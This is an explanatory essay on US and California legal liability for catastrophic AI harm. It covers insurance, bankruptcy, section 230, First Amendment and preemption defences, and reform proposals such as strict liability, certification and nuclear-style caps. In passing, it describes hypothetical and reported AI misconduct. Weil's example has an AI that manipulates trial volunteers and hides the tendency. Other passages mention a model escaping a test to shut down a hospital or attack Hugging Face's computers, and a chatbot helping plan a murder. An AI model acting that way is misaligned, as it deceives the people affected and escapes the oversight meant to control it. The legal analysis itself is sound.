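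The wording of an insurance exclusion can decide whether the deployer has any cover. Some exclusions apply to claims "for" a particular AI harm, while others apply to any loss "arising out of" AI output, which could include a loss only slightly connected to a chatbot. Businesses can also buy AI-specific policies, but some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems the customer can't explain, which might leave a large language model uncovered.

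The companies' insurance might still cover them even though the attacker intended to kill. In a 2018 case about a construction company whose employee had molested a pupil, the California Supreme Court held that the company's careless hiring could count as an accident under its policy. But California doesn't allow insurers to pay punitive damages, so the companies would have to pay those themselves.

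Insurance can also affect how careful a company is. Trout notes that a company may take less care once someone else bears the loss, unless the insurer checks its safety practices, charges more for greater risk or refuses cover. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which didn't fund the research. An article from LawAI compares AI insurance to fire insurance. A homeowner ignores the protection that a fireproof roof gives the neighbours, but an insurer that covers the whole street takes it into account. An insurer of several AI developers could similarly benefit from safety research that no single developer wants to pay for.

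However, a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy that kind of cover. The $200 billion company would pay premiums to protect strangers from losses it could never have paid anyway. This is the main argument for compulsory insurance.

### How a bankrupt company pays

If a developer couldn't pay, it would probably file for bankruptcy. The filing immediately halts most lawsuits against the company. A judge then supervises a plan for dividing the company's assets, and victims have to submit their claims by a deadline. Lenders with security, such as a mortgage over a data centre, are paid first from that property. Victims normally rank alongside suppliers and other ordinary creditors, even when their claims are for a death.

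PG&E's case shows how slow this can be. The utility filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, less than three months after the Camp Fire, expecting wildfire claims of more than $30 billion. That December, it agreed to put $13.5 billion into a trust for individual victims of several fires. Insurers that had already paid their customers' claims got $11 billion in a separate deal.

The insurers received cash, but half of the victims' $13.5 billion was in PG&E shares. When the company left bankruptcy in July 2020, those shares were worth much less than the promised $6.75 billion, and the trust had to wait for the price to recover before selling them. KQED found that the trust spent far more on its own costs in 2020 than it paid to victims. The trust initially paid 30% of each approved claim and had reached about 70% by 2024, nearly six years after the Camp Fire. Many victims also owed their lawyers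 part of what they received.

The trust also took over the company's claims against its former directors and officers, and settled them in 2022 for $117 million, less than 1% of the $13.5 billion. A *Caremark*-type claim, which normally benefits only the company, can therefore help victims after a bankruptcy.

An AI developer's victims might do worse than PG&E's. PG&E still had millions of customers who couldn't easily buy electricity elsewhere, so its shares were likely to recover. An AI developer's customers could switch to another model within days, its best engineers could leave, and it may rent many of its chips.

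Cloud companies with computing contracts would also compete with the victims for the developer's assets. Anthropic has promised to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. Suppose a developer with those contracts and $131.7 billion in assets went bankrupt owing victims $100 billion. Without the contracts, it could pay the victims in full. If the cloud companies could claim the whole $252 billion, they and the victims would each get about 37 cents on the dollar. In practice the cloud companies' claims would be smaller, because they could rent the computers to someone else and the developer would already have paid part of what it owed them.

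A company's bankruptcy doesn't automatically protect its rich owner from lawsuits. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the US Supreme Court rejected a bankruptcy plan that would have shielded the Sackler family, which owned the opioid maker Purdue, from lawsuits by people who hadn't agreed to give up their claims. The Sacklers had offered up to $6 billion in return for that protection. After that decision, the parent company or founders of a bankrupt developer couldn't use the developer's bankruptcy to force the families to give up their claims against them.

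Courts have also resisted attempts by solvent companies to put only their liabilities into bankruptcy. In 2021 Johnson & Johnson moved tens of thousands of claims over its talcum powder into a new subsidiary, which filed for bankruptcy two days later. A federal appeals court threw the case out in 2023 because the subsidiary, which Johnson & Johnson had promised to fund, wasn't in financial distress. A large AI company that tried the same thing would risk the same result. If it instead left the subsidiary with too little money to pay the claims, the victims could ask a court to reverse the transfer of assets.

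## Can federal law or the Constitution block these claims?

The 60 families could prove everything that California law requires and still lose, because federal law overrides state law when the two conflict. A developer could raise four federal defences: a 1996 statute on internet content, the First Amendment, preemption (where federal law displaces state law) and a protection for government contractors.

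### Section 230

Under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a court can't treat a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts bomb-making instructions on a forum, victims can sue the user but usually not the forum. Congress passed the law after a New York court held that a service that removed some offensive posts could be liable for the ones it missed. That ruling gave services a reason not to moderate at all.

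Developers could argue that a chatbot also passes on other people's information, because the model learned from their writing and answers only when a user asks. But section 230 doesn't protect anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating the information. In the invented case, the chatbot wrote a new explanation for the attacker, and the families have no other author to sue. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote section 230, have said it doesn't cover text from generative AI, although judges don't have to agree.

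Courts have had few chances to decide whether section 230 covers text written by an AI model, and no appeals court appears to have ruled on the question. At the hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that poetry written by an AI would fall outside the statute, but the Supreme Court resolved the case without interpreting section 230. OpenAI listed section 230 among its defences in the Raine suit, but Character.AI didn't rely on it when it asked the judge to dismiss *Garcia*.

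The developer has a better argument if the chatbot searched the web and copied a paragraph from someone's page. The federal appeals court that covers California held in a 2008 case about the flat-sharing site Roommates.com that a site loses its protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. A chatbot contributes little if it only copies a recipe for poison, but a great deal if it corrects the recipe and adapts it to the attacker's equipment.

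Victims can also avoid section 230 by suing over something other than content. Hyperdimensional cites *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) as a sign that software companies are losing their protection from tort claims. Two boys died in a high-speed crash, and their parents blamed a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed. The appeals court let the claim proceed because it concerned Snap's own design. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the same court allowed a claim that a modeling-industry website had failed to warn its users about two rapists who were using it to find victims. Section 230 is therefore a weak defense against the claim that OpenAI should have called the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

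A website that hosts open-weight models has a much stronger defense under section 230 than a developer does, because other people made the files it stores. In 2022 a federal judge in California cited section 230 in dismissing a suit to make Google remove the messaging app Telegram from its store. According to a summary from Sen. Blackburn's office, a proposed bill would create a "Bad Samaritan" exception for platforms that purposefully solicit or facilitate content that violates federal criminal law. The exception might cover a host that invited people to upload models built for making weapons, but it would change little for developers.

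### Is a chatbot's answer protected speech?

A developer that calls the model's answers its own speech gains a First Amendment argument but undermines any section 230 defence, which depends on the words being someone else's. The First Amendment limits damages as well as statutes, because a court that awards damages for speech is using the state's power.

The argument has two versions. The first is that developers express themselves through the choices they make in training a model. Elon Musk's company xAI argued this in a suit against Colorado, saying a state law on AI discrimination would force it to alter the "expressive output" of its model Grok, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). The second is that users have a right to receive information, whatever produced it.

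In *Garcia*, Judge Anne Conway let Character.AI's maker assert its users' First Amendment rights but was "not prepared" to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its app to films and video games, which the First Amendment protects, but Conway thought it hadn't explained why words that a model strings together should also count as speech. The free-speech group FIRE supported an immediate appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), but the case settled first.

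Courts will probably hold that the First Amendment protects many chatbot answers, since otherwise a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor. But the First Amendment doesn't protect all speech that helps someone commit a crime, so such a ruling wouldn't settle the 60 families' case.

### Instructions for a crime

Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state can't punish people for advocating violence unless they intend to cause imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. California's Court of Appeal applied that standard to a negligence claim in *Olivia N. v. NBC* (1981). A nine-year-old girl sued NBC after a group of young people attacked her, allegedly copying a scene in a television film. She lost because NBC hadn't incited the attack.

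The First Amendment protects detailed instructions less than it protects a film. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a book that a hired killer had followed when he murdered a woman, her son and the son's nurse. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help murderers, which an AI developer is unlikely to do.

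A developer will therefore argue that carelessness is not enough, and that the families must prove the developer meant to help the attacker or at least knew what the attacker was doing. Without such a rule, the publisher of a chemistry textbook might have to worry about liability for any reader's crimes. OpenAI similarly argues in the Florida State University cases that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

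The families can answer that a chatbot responds to a particular person, who may already have explained what he wants to do, rather than publishing one text for everybody. A pharmacist who recommends an undetectable poison to a customer planning a murder can't rely on the First Amendment, even though the advice is factual. The families can also cite *Weirum*, the radio contest case, in which the California Supreme Court refused to excuse a physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act". *Weirum* was a negligence case, and nobody had shown that the station wanted its listeners to crash.

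OpenAI's November 18 motion in the Tumbler Ridge cases relies on the First Amendment, Infobae reports, and a ruling on it may provide a clearer answer. In April, *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle* (Miller, 2026) suggested that those cases could decide whether chatbot conversations are protected speech. Judge Corley had not ruled on the argument by December 5.

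The defence fits the families' complaint about ChatGPT's replies to the shooter much better than their complaint about OpenAI's decision not to phone the police, because OpenAI published nothing in making that decision. OpenAI could object that a duty to report users would force it to speak, but states have long required doctors and teachers to report child abuse.

The missing detection system in the invented case is harder to classify as conduct or speech. Screening customers and closing accounts seem like conduct, but the harm came from what the chatbot wrote. If a judge treated the claim as an attack on speech, the families would argue that the state has an overwhelming interest in preventing mass killings. The US Supreme Court gave great weight to that kind of interest in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), when it upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills.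 But Congress limited that ban to a defined list of groups. A general duty to be reasonable is vaguer, and a judge might worry that developers would respond by blocking many harmless chemistry questions.

### Published weights as speech

In the open-weight version of the invented case, the developer could argue that publishing the weights was itself speech. The best-known precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), in which a mathematician wanted to publish an encryption program without a government licence. A panel of the federal appeals court in California ruled for him because programmers use source code to exchange ideas. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

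The case for First Amendment protection is weaker for weights than for source code. The *Bernstein* panel left open whether its reasoning covered code that only a machine can read, and weights are close to that kind of code. But researchers study weights and build on each other's work, so a court could still find some expression in publishing them.

That might not protect the developer from paying damages. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), the California Supreme Court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but held that a judge could ban its publication to protect trade secrets because the ban wasn't aimed at the program's message. The 60 families likewise object to what the weights let the attacker do, not to any idea in them. A law requiring official permission before every release would face a more serious First Amendment challenge than a damages claim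 afterwards.

### What has Washington done about state AI laws?

Congress can pass a statute that expressly displaces state law. A federal law can also displace state law even if it doesn't say so, when it regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room or when a company can't obey both. Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, so attempts to displace state law have so far come mostly from the executive branch.

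President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register), led the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also denies some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges. The task force planned to argue that state laws burden interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal regulations, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*.

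The Justice Department does not appear to have sued California over its AI laws. In April 2026 it joined xAI's case against Colorado, arguing that the state's AI discrimination law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court ruled. The equal protection argument would not work against SB 53, which does not deal with discrimination. The commerce argument is more relevant but faces a difficult precedent. In 2023 the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms were in other states.

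In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which state laws like Colorado's would be preempted if they conflict with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's reply that the commission has no power to preempt state law. *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) supports EPIC. In that case, a musician lost her arm after being injected with a nausea drug, and the manufacturer argued that federal approval of the label barred her claim. The US Supreme Court rejected that defence and gave no weight to the drug regulator's statement that such claims were preempted.

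Supporters of preemption say that companies can't easily follow fifty sets of rules. The technology trade group CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Opponents answer that states have acted because Congress hasn't. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes a Republican legislator from Utah who calls states "laboratories of democracy". The case for uniform rules is stronger for reporting forms and deadlines than for negligence, since carmakers and drug companies already operate under fifty states' tort law.

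### Would the bills in Congress stop the families?

The main bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced in July. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53 as one of the bill's targets.

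The bill would leave states free to enforce general laws that don't target AI developers. Section 1714 of the Civil Code is clearly such a law. AB 316 singles out AI, but it would probably survive because it deals with a defence in court, not any of the three areas. SB 53's protection for whistleblowers might survive for a similar reason.

The families could even gain some evidence. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, as they do under SB 53, and also pay for a yearly audit. They would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. That requirement would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack.

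A clause preserving state law doesn't always save a tort claim. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the US Supreme Court barred a suit over a car without an airbag because federal rules had deliberately let carmakers choose among safety devices. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would need an outside assessment of whether their safeguards make a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that passed might argue that a jury can't reconsider the same balance. *Wyeth* suggests that this argument would fail because federal approval usually sets a minimum standard, but the assessment would still be good evidence that the developer took care.

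The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a greater threat to the families' claims. It urges Congress to stop states from "penaliz[ing]" developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models, but also says states should keep enforcing their general laws against developers. Those recommendations conflict if a family brings an ordinary negligence claim over a murder. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) describes the plan as a shield against lawsuits, while the law firm blog Alston Privacy finds its scope unclear. Damages compensate victims and aren't normally called a penalty, so whether a statute blocked these claims would depend heavily on its wording.

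| Federal measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on SB 53 | Effect on the families' negligence claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | In force | None directly, but the Justice Department could sue | None |
| Federal Trade Commission statement | Proposed | Little, since it is aimed at laws like Colorado's | None |
| White House framework | Recommendation to Congress | Would displace much of it | Could bar it, depending on the wording |
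| FRONTIER Act, July text | Not passed | Would displace most of it | Very little |
| FRONTIER Act, November plan | Outline only | Would displace only the parts weaker than federal law | Probably very little |

The last row reflects a change Trahan announced on November 19, which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal act does. The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. Democrats will then control both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what the party will do about AI.

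Under the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the act doesn't apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. This clause adds little, because the US Constitution already has the same effect. Another clause has more effect, because it makes SB 53 yield to a developer's contract with a federal agency if the two strictly conflict. Neither clause limits a family's tort claim.

### Models supplied to the military

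A company that builds equipment for the government has a separate defence, from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia, and its co-pilot drowned because the escape hatch opened outwards against the water. The US Supreme Court held that state law can't make a military supplier pay for a design defect if:

1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications
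2. the equipment met them
3. the supplier warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government didn't

The Court reasoned that the government is immune from suits over such design choices, and that without the defence, suppliers would pass the cost of damages on to the government. The defence applies to ordinary tort claims, so it can defeat a claim that does not rely on an AI statute.

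The government contractor defence would be strongest for a developer that removed a safeguard at the military's request after explaining the consequences. It would be weak if the military bought the same model as everyone else. In a 1992 asbestos case, the federal appeals court that covers California refused to apply the defence to goods that ordinary customers could also buy. "Reasonably precise specifications" may also be hard to show for a model, because an agency can specify test scores but not how the model will behave in every situation. A developer that hid a bad test result would fail the third condition.

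Defendants can receive broader protection when the deaths occur in combat. In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the United States and the makers of the ship's air-defence system, and the same appeals court rejected all their claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). A developer whose model helped the military choose targets would rely on that decision. Courts have since disagreed about how far this protection extends when a contractor does something the military hadn't approved.

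### Which defence could end the invented case?

Under current law, only the First Amendment could defeat the 60 families' claim entirely. A court would have to hold that the chatbot's answers were protected speech, that carelessness isn't enough to make a company pay for them, and that the claim over the missing detection system is really a claim about the answers. A court could reach any one of these conclusions, but seems unlikely to reach all three if the attacker had made his purpose clear.

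Congress could end the case with much more certainty. In 2005 it barred most suits against gun makers over crimes other people commit with their products, and in 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously used that law to throw out a suit by Mexico. A similar law for AI developers would defeat the families' claims however careless the company had been. It might not protect a developer whose model escaped from a test and shut down a hospital, because no third party would have committed a crime.

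## Should the liability rule for catastrophic AI harm be changed?

Under current California law, the 60 families will probably have to prove that the developer was careless. Some reformers would make developers pay even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. Others would protect developers who pass an outside inspection from many lawsuits.

### Making developers pay for near misses

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil argues that courts should hold frontier AI developers strictly liable for the harm their models cause, as they do people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger. He thinks negligence law is too narrow. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court considers whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger. Similarly, a developer that follows every known best practice could escape liability, even though nobody yet knows how to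 make these models safe. If it had to pay regardless, it would have to consider whether to release the model at all. Weil would rather leave that decision to the developer than to a regulator, because the developer knows its own model better.

Even under strict liability, some harms would be too large for any company to pay for. Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses, which are smaller accidents that suggest the company was running a much larger risk. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. A more capable system with the same tendency might hide it until it could do something far worse. The company would therefore pay for the volunteers' injuries and for the catastrophe it had risked.

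Whether this works depends on how common near misses are. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion and the developer can pay at most $10 billion for one incident.

| Near misses per catastrophe | Punitive damages needed for each | Can the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $5 billion | Yes |
| 500 | $10 billion | Only just |
| 10 | $500 billion | No |

Weil concedes that if near misses are rare, the government may need to approve models before release, as it does with medicines.

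Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. The drug company could train its system to be honest with volunteers but leave it just as likely to deceive everyone else. Weil accepts this possibility and would allow the extra damages only if the cheapest ways to prevent the small harm would also reduce the large risk. That limit is sensible, but a court would have to estimate how closely the small harm and the large risk are connected, and how large that risk is when it has never materialised. Weil says researchers still need to develop methods for making these estimates.

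The legal obstacles are at least as serious. A near miss may not meet California's test for punitive damages. The legislature could change that test, but it couldn't change the US Supreme Court's view that the Constitution rarely allows punitive damages to reach ten times the compensation. If compensation for the volunteers' injuries came to $20 million, a $5 billion award would be 250 times as much. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* suggests legislation to put part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. That might make large awards easier to defend politically, but it wouldn't remove the constitutional problem.

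### Benefits the developer doesn't receive

Ramakrishnan's objection that a developer receives only part of a model's benefits applies to more than open-weight releases. Suppose a model could answer detailed questions about medicine doses. The answers would be worth $100 million to society, including $30 million that the developer would earn, and their misuse would cause an average of $50 million in harm.

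Under strict liability, the developer would lose $20 million by allowing the answers, so it would make the model refuse. The public would then lose answers worth $50 million more than the harm they cause. Under negligence, a jury could decide that answering was reasonable. The developer would then keep its $30 million, but the people harmed would get nothing.

Weil replies that the government should subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't help, because the developer would receive it whether or not the model answered questions about doses. The government would have to pay at least $20 million for those particular answers, and then do the same for thousands of other abilities. He is right that no government is likely to manage this. But his argument is much stronger for medical advice than for help with designing viruses, which few people need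 and which could kill many people.

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence law applies to the decision to release a model. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a company can breach its duty of care by selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. A California court could similarly find a developer careless for releasing a model that nobody knew how to make safe. Negligence and strict liability would then differ less than Weil suggests, mainly in cases where a model causes harm even though its developer had good reasons to release it.

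Negligence also gives a company more reason to be careful when a harm would be too large to pay for, as Shavell pointed out, because a careful company owes nothing. Ramakrishnan imagines a company worth less than $1 trillion choosing between two ways to release a model. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but one disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion. If the company must pay however careful it was, either disaster would take everything it has, so it might as well choose the more profitable release.

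### When a malfunction is evidence enough

Ramakrishnan warns that even experts outside the industry may be unwilling to help victims prove negligence. Many used to work for the leading developers and may still own shares in them. Independent testers also depend on the developers for access to the models.

He would therefore let a jury infer carelessness from a model's behaviour alone if the model had plainly malfunctioned. Courts already allow a similar inference under *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") when an accident is of a kind that doesn't usually happen without negligence. A stronger version of his rule would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

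Ramakrishnan offers two main ways to define a malfunction:

- The model did something that would be a crime or a deliberate civil wrong if a person did it. A model that broke out of a test and shut down a hospital would meet this definition.
- The model violated a clear safety expectation held by its users or other people. As with the consumer expectations test, this would probably help the 60 families only if the attacker had made his purpose clear.

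A drawback of the rule is that lawyers who don't need to prove carelessness have less reason to search a company's files, and what they find there can alert the public and regulators. Ramakrishnan doesn't think this justifies making an injured person pay for a longer lawsuit. He also expects lawyers to keep looking, because evidence of bad conduct increases the damages. The Raine family, for example, alleges that OpenAI rushed its chatbot to market over the objections of safety researchers.

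### Companies that would rather not know

Ramakrishnan's most serious worry, that lawsuits discourage companies from investigating danger, applies to every kind of liability. Strict liability would only partly solve this, since evidence of what a company knew could still lead to punitive damages. Regulators often force makers of other dangerous products to run tests. AI developers have much less supervision, although the public depends on them to discover what their models can do.

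A company that already faces ruin may also become more reckless. If it learns that its model has caused a disaster, it has until the end of the trial to earn enough to survive. Rushing out a more powerful model might be its best chance, and a second disaster would cost the owners little if they were already going to lose everything.

Legislators could reduce these problems by adding penalties or extra damages for a developer that failed to look for the harm, disclose it or hire independent evaluators. They could also make directors personally liable after some catastrophes. Ramakrishnan considers such rules worth exploring but doubts they would be enough. He wants independent inspectors with the legal power to check developers' work before anyone is hurt. In September 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous abilities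 hadn't yet emerged, but he now says they are emerging.

Weil remains more sceptical of regulation. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) rejects the view that lawsuits should mainly fill gaps until regulation arrives. He argues elsewhere that no regulator could write rules that guarantee safety, short of a worldwide ban on the most capable models. This is a good argument against a fixed list of precautions, but it is less persuasive against having inspectors check whether a developer has run the right tests and acted on the results.

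### Protection for developers that pass an inspection

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would use protection from lawsuits to persuade developers to accept inspection. The scheme is voluntary and works as follows:

1. A government commission licenses several private bodies that are independent of the AI industry.
2. A developer chooses one of them and agrees to meet its safety and security standards.
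3. The private body audits the developer every year and certifies it if it passes.
4. While certified, the developer can't owe damages in tort for other people's misuse of its models, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
5. The commission can cancel a private body's licence for negligent supervision, and every developer that body certified then loses its protection.

The protection wouldn't cover a developer's own use of its models. If a model escaped from a test and attacked someone else's computers, as happened to Hugging Face, the victims could still sue the developer.

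Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. Nobody can sue the phone company because a fraudster used a phone, and a model has more uses than a phone. He imagines a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence, and asks whether the seller should pay for everything anyone does with the water. He also fears that a single bad verdict could set back the American industry for months in its competition with China. Another of his fears is that open-weight developers would almost always lose, because a closed model could always have had stronger safeguards.

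The comparison is weakest in a case like the 60 families', because a phone company doesn't help a caller plan a murder, whereas the chatbot may have answered the attacker's questions one by one. Ball also complains that only about half of the money from tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. But unlike the vaccine scheme, his proposal would take away a claim without providing any compensation in its place.

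If the developer held a certificate and the jury divided the fault as before, the 60 families would lose their claim against the developer unless its conduct was much worse than careless. The deployer, a much smaller company, would still owe them up to $780 million and could be left to pay most of the damages.

Another danger is that developers may choose the most lenient of the competing private inspectors. Ball addresses this with the collective punishment in step 5, which gives each developer a reason to avoid an inspector with careless clients. He admits this is a "blunt instrument". The government might hesitate to use it against an inspector that had certified half the industry, and cancelling the licence after an attack would come too late for people who had already died.

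In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball grants that supporters of liability "have a point". His paper offers a milder version in which the full protection applies only below a certain number of deaths or amount of damage, such as $500 million. Above that level, the developer would have either no protection or only a presumption that it had been careful.

### What happened to California's version

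California's SB 813 began as a more generous version of the same idea. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which sponsored the bill and hoped to become one of the certifying bodies. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the attorney general would have chosen these bodies for three-year terms. Certification of a model would have protected its developer, deployers and users from claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. In the committee's example, a company notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but still puts cars that use it on the road, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the developer.

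Groups that rarely agree opposed the bill. The trial lawyers' association, Consumer Attorneys of California, argued that courts can already treat compliance with good standards as evidence of care, so a company doesn't need immunity as well. Children's and technology-policy groups said immunity would let developers cut corners. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet objected that the bill's terms were too vague and that it gave industry too little influence over the standards.

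In response, Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. The presumption would disappear if the plaintiff produced evidence that the court found contrary to it. This change removed most of the bill's value to developers. Families suing for negligence must produce evidence of carelessness anyway, and a presumption of care does little against a strict liability claim, where care is not a defence.

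SB 813 stalled in May 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *California SB 813 AI Safety Commission 2026* (2026), then passed the Senate 31–7 the following January. By June its subject had changed to a state AI standards and safety commission, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). LegiScan's *CA SB813* records the final votes on August 30 as 67–6 in the Assembly and 39–0 in the Senate. The bill became law on September 9 under the title "Independent verification organizations", according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

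It is unclear whether the presumption survived these rewrites. Even without it, a certificate could serve as evidence of care, and a failed inspection as evidence against the developer.

### Protection that begins when enough people die

A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have protected developers of the most expensive models against claims over disasters such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish safety reports and not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, Anthropic opposed it, and it doesn't appear to have become law.

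The threshold has the opposite effect from Ball's milder proposal. The 60 families could still have sued, because the number of deaths was below the threshold, but a careless developer whose model helped to kill 100 people could have owed nothing. The best argument for such a rule is that no company can insure itself against an unlimited loss. That argument supports capping what a developer owes and compensating victims from another source, rather than leaving them with nothing.

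Some legislators want to expand liability instead. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would create a federal right to sue AI developers under product liability.

### Copying nuclear power

In 2024, Trout proposed a compromise based on the way the United States insures nuclear reactors. Only the developer would be liable for an AI catastrophe, even if it had been careful. The law would limit its total liability and require it to buy insurance. Victims would know whom to sue and wouldn't have to prove carelessness.

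The nuclear system comes from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and has several layers:

1. The operator of each large nuclear plant buys $500 million of private insurance.
2. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly instalments of no more than about $25 million. With about 95 reactors, this raises roughly $15 billion.
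3. Beyond a total of about $16 billion, including a surcharge for legal costs, the industry owes nothing more. Congress has promised to consider further help for the victims.

The second layer gives operators a financial reason to care about safety at each other's plants. It would be harder to copy for AI because there are few frontier developers. Five companies paying $158 million each, plus $500 million of insurance, would provide about $1.3 billion, less than the $1.5 billion loss in the invented case. To match the nuclear total, each company would have to promise about $3 billion. The leading developers could probably afford that, but a small company that publishes a dangerous open-weight model might be unable to.

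Weil objects that a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes. The figures support him. The $200 billion company in the earlier example faced an expected loss of $200 million from a catastrophe. A $16 billion cap on its liability would cut that to $16 million. Its insurer would also have little reason to demand expensive precautions, because halving the risk would save only $8 million in expected claims.

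Trout's reply relies more on what a good insurer does than on the size of the premium. An insurer that faces one huge claim has reason to study how accidents happen, inspect its customers and press for stricter regulation. It may also be less optimistic than an AI company's founders. In his 2025 article on regulation by insurance, Trout expects these effects to be strongest for rare catastrophes, where ordinary market pressure does little to make companies careful. He favours a specialised insurer or a mutual owned jointly by the developers, and would not let a developer meet the insurance requirement through a captive, an insurer it owns itself. He doesn't claim that insurance can replace regulation.

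Making the developer the only defendant would also give deployers less reason to supervise their customers. The developer could require supervision in its contracts, but it would then have to check that thousands of deployers were complying.

### What a panel of experts thought

There is little direct evidence about which approach would prevent more deaths, because no country has tried these rules on frontier AI for long. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, RAND researchers Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) instead asked 24 American experts in AI technology and policy about 11 categories of legal and policy measures. The experts answered similar questions over three rounds in January and February 2025 and could revise their views after learning what the others thought, a format known as a Delphi study.

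The experts thought the two most promising categories were voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors as the least promising. They weren't enthusiastic about most of the options and became more doubtful about their feasibility as the study went on.

These results support Ramakrishnan's concern about companies that avoid looking for danger, but they fit Ball's voluntary scheme better than Ramakrishnan's proposal for compulsory inspection, which they do not support. The experts judged whether each measure was feasible as well as desirable, so a low ranking may partly reflect their view of what Congress would pass. They also answered before the Hugging Face attack and before California passed SB 53 and SB 813. Their expectation that states would do more than the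 federal government has held up well so far.

### Who should pay when the developer was careful?

The proposals differ most clearly when applied to two versions of the invented case, one with a careful developer and one with a careless one. The table assumes that each scheme covers the attack.

| Rule | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Ramakrishnan's negligence rule | Owes nothing | Owes up to $870 million |
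| Weil's strict liability | Owes compensation | Owes compensation |
| Ball's certification | Owes nothing | Owes nothing if certified, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent |
| Trout's nuclear model | Owes compensation up to the cap, backed by insurance | The same |

The disagreement in the middle column is partly about fairness. Weil and Trout would make the company and its customers pay for losses caused by bad luck, while Ramakrishnan and Ball would mostly leave those losses with the victims to avoid discouraging useful models. Studies of incentives can't settle who should fairly bear the loss. But a public compensation fund could pay the families without making a careful developer liable.

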